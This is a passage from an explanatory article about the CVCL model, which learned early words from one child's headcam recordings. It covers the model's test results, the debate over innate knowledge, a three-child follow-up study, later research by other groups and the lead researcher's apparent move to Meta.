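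In one version of the model, Vong and colleagues froze the vision network without training it, so its visual features were random. This model still partly learned a few words, such as "sand" and "car", but it did much worse overall. Matching words to images is far easier for a model that has already learned to represent images.

CLIP is a widely used OpenAI network that also learns by matching images with text. On the first test, CVCL came within five points of CLIP overall, after rounding, and within 5% of it on half of the concepts. This is impressive for a model trained on 61 hours of video, but the test favored CVCL. Its training and test frames came from the same set of videos, so it had already learned from the rooms and toys in the test, while CLIP had trained on pictures from the web. Vong and Lake later trained a modified version on entirely separate videos of S, and it scored 57.1%.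 Familiarity with the particular videos therefore explains little of the result, but familiarity with the child's home may explain more.

The second test removed that advantage, and the gap with CLIP grew much wider. CVCL scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 concepts, although it was above chance on another 42. Some of these words were rare in the training data. S's parents said "ball" in 481 examples but "kayak", "pizza" and "tricycle" in only three each. CVCL's overall score was only 34.7%, but neither damaged version did better than chance, so CVCL had learned something about these words that carried over to unfamiliar pictures.

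The labelled classifier used the same kind of vision network, pretrained on S's video, but learned from images labelled with the correct category. It scored 90.7% on isolated objects, so the visual features were good enough to tell most of them apart. CVCL's main problem was therefore connecting those features to the right words, given only what S's parents happened to say.

Vong and colleagues also used the classifier to estimate how many mentions in ordinary speech one direct label is worth. Trained on only 1% of the labelled frames from S's videos, the classifier scored 65.9% on the first test, slightly above CVCL. They compared the number of examples each model had and calculated that a label is worth at least seven mentions. They concluded that a model can learn many early words from ten to a hundred natural examples. But they tested only words for visible things, while the training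 vocabulary had more than 2,000 words of all kinds.

The details of the design mattered less. A version that took word order into account scored 58.9% on the first test, and one that used a single frame per utterance scored 59.3%.

### What the model learned, and why it confused "hand" with "sand"

To see how CVCL had organised its concepts, Vong and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of 100 frames for each of the 22 concepts and compared these averages with the word embeddings. Concepts with similar average frame embeddings tended to have similar word embeddings, with a correlation of 0.37. The closer a concept's word embedding was to its average frame embedding, the better the model did on that concept.

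Some words covered several groups of images. "Stairs" matched both the wooden stairs indoors and a blue set outdoors, and "puzzle" matched alphabet puzzles and animal puzzles. Older theories of categorisation often needed a special mechanism to form such subgroups. John Anderson's model, which Vong had adapted at Adelaide, for example, has an explicit rule for when to start a new group. CVCL formed subgroups without such a rule, even though it has only one embedding for each word.

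The model could also sometimes locate an object within a frame. Vong and colleagues mapped the image regions that most influenced how well the model matched a frame to a word. These regions often covered the object for "ball" and "car", but sometimes missed it for "cat" and "paper". The examples in the main article are hand-picked frames with a clearly visible object, so they don't show how often this works. The supplement adds some randomly selected frames.

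"Hand" was among the model's worst words. S's parents mostly said it when S was playing with sand, so CVCL linked it to sand. Vong told the radio programme Science Friday that hands appear throughout the recordings, whatever anyone is saying, because S is always handling things. Seeing sand therefore predicts the word "hand" much better than seeing a hand does.

The loss doesn't prevent this mistake. It separates frames from utterances that don't go with them, but "hand" and "sand" both go with frames of sand, so both words end up close to those frames and to each other. The one-name assumption, which the 2022 networks also lacked, might lead a child to look for another meaning for "hand". But the lack of this assumption may not fully explain the mistake. Hands also vary a lot in appearance from frame to frame, and CLIP did relatively poorly on "hand" too.

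### How far the result goes

CVCL's task is harder than a child's in several ways. The model learns from separate still frames, while a child sees events unfold, which probably matters most for learning verbs. Its training data covers only about 1% of S's waking hours in that period. Because it learns passively, it also can't pick up a toy, point at something or follow a parent's gaze to find out what a word means.

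Other differences help the model. It receives typed words with the boundaries already marked, while a baby has to find words in a stream of sound. The transcripts do, however, lose useful cues such as emphasis. The model also trains on the same recordings many times, while a child experiences each moment once. Vong and colleagues noted that contrastive learning can also work on a continuous stream of experience, as it had in the 2022 simulations, but they didn't show this for the headcam data. Although the model receives the recordings passively, it gets some help from S's choices about what to approach, hold and look at.

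Some of these differences help CVCL relative to a child and others hurt it, so its score doesn't estimate how well a child would do by association alone. The paper concludes that a fairly generic network can learn a useful number of word-referent mappings from part of one child's experience, which weakens the argument that word learning needs strong built-in biases because it would otherwise be too hard.

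Vong and colleagues did not rule out that children have and use such biases. They said that grammar, social cues, the one-name assumption, attention to shape and the testing of explicit guesses might improve learning, especially later in development. They suggested adding these to CVCL one at a time to measure what each contributes. They also limited their claim to one part of meaning. CVCL learns only which images go with a word, while knowing a word also involves connecting it to beliefs, intentions and general knowledge.

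## Public debate, the three-child study and the move to industry (2024–2026)

In interviews about the *Science* paper, Vong said more about what the result should mean for the old debate over how much of language is innate.

### What Vong said about innate knowledge

A week after the paper came out, Vong said on Science Friday's *What An AI Learns From A Baby's-Eye View Of The World* (2024) that CVCL was something like 5% built in and 95% experience. These figures apply only to the model and not to children, and they are rough because there is no agreed way to measure innate knowledge against experience. Vong didn't guess what split other researchers would favour, but hoped the work would persuade them that a learner needs little beyond experience.

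Vong told the Washington Post that nothing built into the network gives it clues about language or its structure. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* repeated the remark. It is nearly right, but the training does assume that speech correlates with visible things, as Vong and colleagues state in the paper. This is much weaker than assuming one name per object.

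In *AI learns language through the experience of a single child*, Dolan (2024) quoted Vong's more exact claim that generic associative learning is "sufficient for breaking into early word learning" without the extra constraints that others had thought necessary. Vong agreed when Science Friday's presenter asked whether the team was saying only that this approach can get a model started, and not that children's brains work this way. That October, he also discussed the subject for an hour and a half in It's Innate's podcast episode *Is Word Learning Innate or Learned?* (2024).

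### The gap between children's data and a language model's

Vong's other main theme was how much data language models need. Vong told Dolan that the models train on billions or trillions of words, while people manage with hundreds of millions, so it isn't clear what the models' success implies about human learning. In a *Nature* news story by Elizabeth Gibney, reposted by Portside as *AI Learning Through a Baby's Eyes*, Vong said, "We don't get given the internet when we're born." CVCL was an attempt to start with data on a child's scale.

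Lake also said, in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, that today's models don't need as much input as they get to generalise meaningfully. CVCL supports this only for a narrow skill. It picks one picture out of four and can't produce a sentence, so it doesn't show that a chatbot could learn from as few words as a child hears. A much harder goal is to train a model on only one child's data and have it do well on a large set of tasks. In a New York Times story that also ran in The Star as *From baby talk to baby artificial intelligence*, Lake said this would be a huge achievement.

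Vong was open about what the model leaves out. When a parent says "run", S is usually the one running, so the model would learn to link the word to a view that bobs up and down. "Uh-oh" is another early word, but much of its meaning is in the tone, which transcripts lose. Vong also suggested on Science Friday that children may need further mechanisms to learn more complex words, perhaps something like the next-word prediction that language models use.

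### How other researchers responded

Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist at Skidmore College, had helped make SAYCam but took no part in the new study. She told Scientific American that she had thought nobody could learn a word's meaning without some specific machinery built into the mind. "Now I see that, in at least one case, it is possible," she said. According to Vong, one of the paper's reviewers had also thought the result impossible until reading the paper.

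Heather Bortfeld, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, told Gibney that these were among the strongest data she had seen against the need for special language mechanisms. She also pointed out that children's experiences vary greatly, so one child's recordings might not represent other children's.

Several researchers accepted the result but questioned how much it shows about children. Linda Smith, whose laboratory experiments with Chen Yu had helped establish cross-situational learning, called it an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT made much the same point to the Washington Post. In Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd called the results "existence proofs", meaning that they show one way children might learn.

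Vong and colleagues accept this limit, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a possibility. Kidd suggested checking whether the model makes the same mistakes as children. Toddlers often apply a word too broadly, for example by calling every man "Daddy". Lake had already noticed that CVCL did very well on "sand" but no better than chance on "hand", and said that such quirks don't fit the order in which children learn words. This counts against CVCL as a description of how a child learns, but not against the narrower claim that the recordings contain enough information to learn many words by association.

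Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, objected that the study covers only nouns for physical objects, while children also begin to grasp verbs, sentence structure and abstract concepts early on. Vong answered on Science Friday that children usually start with object words, and that the group wanted to go on to verbs, colour words, adjectives and prepositions. The group's earlier work gave some reason for optimism, because a network trained only on S's transcripts had learned to separate nouns from verbs, although it did not have to recognise actions such as running to do so.

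Andrei Barbu, a research scientist at MIT, raised a different problem in TIME's *AI Learns to Speak Like a Baby*. The camera recorded a child already interacting with the world and parents responding. When S picked up a ball, the ball filled the view and a parent might well name it. The model was therefore "harvesting what that child knows", Barbu said, and 61 hours of footage from a robot would not be nearly as useful. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist and one of SAYCam's makers, similarly described such recordings as "only the residue of an active learner".

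This objection is hard to answer with the existing model, and it complicates Vong's 5% figure. If infants have an innate tendency to reach for things or follow a parent's gaze, its effects are already in the video, and the model benefits without having the tendency. But the model misses what S learned by acting. Vong made that point about the word "hand", telling Gibney that babies have their own hands and a lot of experience with them. The recordings capture some results of S's actions but not the experience of acting, and it isn't clear which matters more.

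### Three children instead of one

Two other objections were easier to test. Bortfeld was concerned about relying on a single child, and CVCL's first set of test images came from the same videos as its training data. Vong had told Dolan in 2024 that the group wanted to try the other two SAYCam children. The obstacle was the lack of transcripts.

Vong and Lake used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, to transcribe about 500 hours of video from all three children, and released their results as a preprint in July 2025. This gave them around 266,000 utterances for training, about seven times as many as CVCL had, and another 49,000 for checking and testing the models. They trained separate models for each child (S, A and Y), using only that child's recordings for both the vision and language networks.

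Whisper's automatic transcripts sometimes contained repeated phrases that no one had said, which Vong and Lake filtered out. Whisper was also poor at telling speakers apart, so this time they kept everyone's speech, including the child's.

They first used the 22-category test from the *Science* paper, on which the original model had scored 61.6%. They then built a 41-category test for each child, with the same words for every child but frames from that child's videos. As before, guessing would give 25%.

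| Training recordings | Training utterances | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the videos used for CVCL | 39,649 | 22 categories | 56.9% |
| S, only other videos | 91,953 | 22 categories | 57.1% |
| S, all videos | 122,571 | 22 categories | 63.2% |
| S, all videos | 122,571 | 41 categories, S's frames | 51% |
| Y, all videos | 71,101 | 41 categories, Y's frames | 49% |
| A, all videos | 72,810 | 41 categories, A's frames | 43% |

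The first row shows that automatic transcription lowered the score by about five points, although Vong and Lake had also changed the vision network and given the language network some information about word order. They think the transcription errors did so little harm because the test words are common and a child's view changes slowly. If Whisper places a word a second or two early, the object is often still in view.

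The second row counters the objection about overlapping videos, because the score held up when the model had never seen the test videos. The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate videos supplied more than twice as many utterances, which could have offset some loss in the score.

Using all of S's recordings raised the score to 63.2%, a modest gain for about three times as much data. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra videos mostly showed more of the same things, or that some categories are too hard for any model. They note that even CLIP had scored only slightly higher. But the 2024 classifier trained on labelled frames did far better, so the images contain more usable information than either model extracted.

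On the 41 categories, models for all three children did much better than chance. This answers the worry that S was a lucky choice, at least within SAYCam. But Vong and Lake tested each model only on frames from its own child's videos, so the study doesn't show whether a model that learned "cup" in one home would recognise a cup in another. They also tried two more powerful language networks, and neither was consistently better than the simple one.

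The tests themselves also had two problems. Because Vong and Lake had divided the recordings differently for different purposes, some of the videos used for S's 41-category test were also used for training. The tests for A and Y had no such overlap, so Y's 49% is more reliable evidence than S's 51%. Vong and Lake also used CLIP to find candidate frames for all three tests before checking them by hand, which probably favoured frames in which the object was easy to recognise.

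The model for A did worse even though A's training set was slightly larger than Y's. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that A's recordings contained fewer moments when the speech matched the view, because A's parents often talked to each other about unrelated things. Children can learn words by overhearing adults, but in earlier experiments the new words usually had to be relevant to what the child could see.

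The study's figures only partly support this explanation. In the data they used to decide when to stop training, Vong and Lake selected utterances that CLIP rated as matching their video frames well. About 14% of S's utterances passed, compared with 10% for both A and Y. If poor matching were the whole explanation, a smaller share of A's utterances than Y's should have passed. But these figures come from only a few dozen videos per child, and the parents' conversations may have been concentrated in other videos.

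### Later tests by other groups

Other groups have since tested how far this kind of learning goes, and the least favourable result came from a larger collection. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained models on BabyView, which has 863 hours of headcam video from 31 children. They first measured how well the speech matched the video. They had CLIP score the similarity of each utterance to its own frame, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. Their alignment measure is

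$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q)$$

Here *P* is the distribution of scores for the real pairs, *Q* is the distribution for the shuffled pairs, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different the two are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView 0.012. By this measure, what infants hear has very little to do with what they see at that moment. Lin and colleagues note that *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) also found that speech and sight seldom match in such recordings.

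They then tested the models on words from their own training vocabulary, with two choices per question. A contrastive model trained on BabyView scored 53.4% on nouns and adjectives, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The same type of model scored 68.8% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

At first sight this contradicts Vong and Lake, but the tests are very different. Lin and colleagues used realistic and cartoon pictures, and they deliberately included rare words. The closer comparison is with CVCL's test on isolated objects, where it scored 34.7% with four choices. A simple correction for guessing puts the two on the same scale:

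$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy, *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, and *k* is the share of questions the model would have to reliably get right to reach *a* if it guessed on the rest. CVCL's *k* is about 0.49 on frames from S's videos but only 0.13 on isolated objects. For the BabyView model it is 0.07. Both models are therefore weak on unfamiliar pictures, and CVCL's better-known result depends on testing it on frames from S's videos, the source of its training data. BabyView also combines videos from many homes, so its model may have been trained on fewer repeated views of the same ball or crib.

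Lin and colleagues also found that contrastive learning can tolerate a lot of noise. When they mismatched three-quarters of the photographs and captions, the model's overall score, which includes grammar questions, fell only from 66.5% to 61.2%. When they mismatched all of them, it fell to chance. A minority of clear matches can be enough for learning, which may be why CVCL learned anything from speech that often refers to things out of view. Lin and colleagues think better models will need to follow references over longer periods and use cues such as pointing and gaze. Vong and Lake had also called for models that learn from actions and social interaction. Such models would also begin to address Barbu's objection.

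A more favourable result came from *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), which introduced BabyCL, a model that goes through a child's recordings once, in order. It stores earlier examples to revisit, much as Vong and Lake's 2022 networks recalled earlier trials. BabyCL still learned links between words and objects, so this kind of learning doesn't require the hundreds of passes through shuffled data used to train CVCL.

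It is less certain that such models learn the way children do. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) notes that the 2024 results don't separate two problems, learning to see and learning which word goes with what. To study the second on its own, the researchers gave their models vision networks that were already trained. The models improved strongly with more data, and the best ones grouped words with related meanings. But their learning followed a substantially different course from children's. Kidd had asked for this kind of comparison, and so far it suggests that children do something beyond what the models do, or something different.

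### From NYU to Meta

Vong and Lake both listed New York University as their affiliation on the July 2025 preprint. Lake moved to Princeton University that year, according to a CV that Lake (2025) posted. The NYU Center for Data Science still listed Vong as a research scientist in February 2026, but by April a profile on an aggregator site listed Vong as working on neural interfaces at Meta Reality Labs. Vong's move is likely, since university staff pages often go out of date, but it is not certain, since an aggregator is weaker evidence than a statement from Vong or Meta.

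Reality Labs develops neural interfaces in the form of wristbands that let people control a computer without a keyboard or touchscreen. Meta's *Six Teams Receive Funding to Tackle Innovation in Neuromotor Control and Ethics* explains that sensors in the band detect electrical signals from the muscles of the wrist and hand, and software turns them into commands for devices such as smart glasses. According to Meta Reality Labs' *Demo*, the neural networks that interpret these signals were trained on data from thousands of people, so a new user doesn't have to calibrate the band first.
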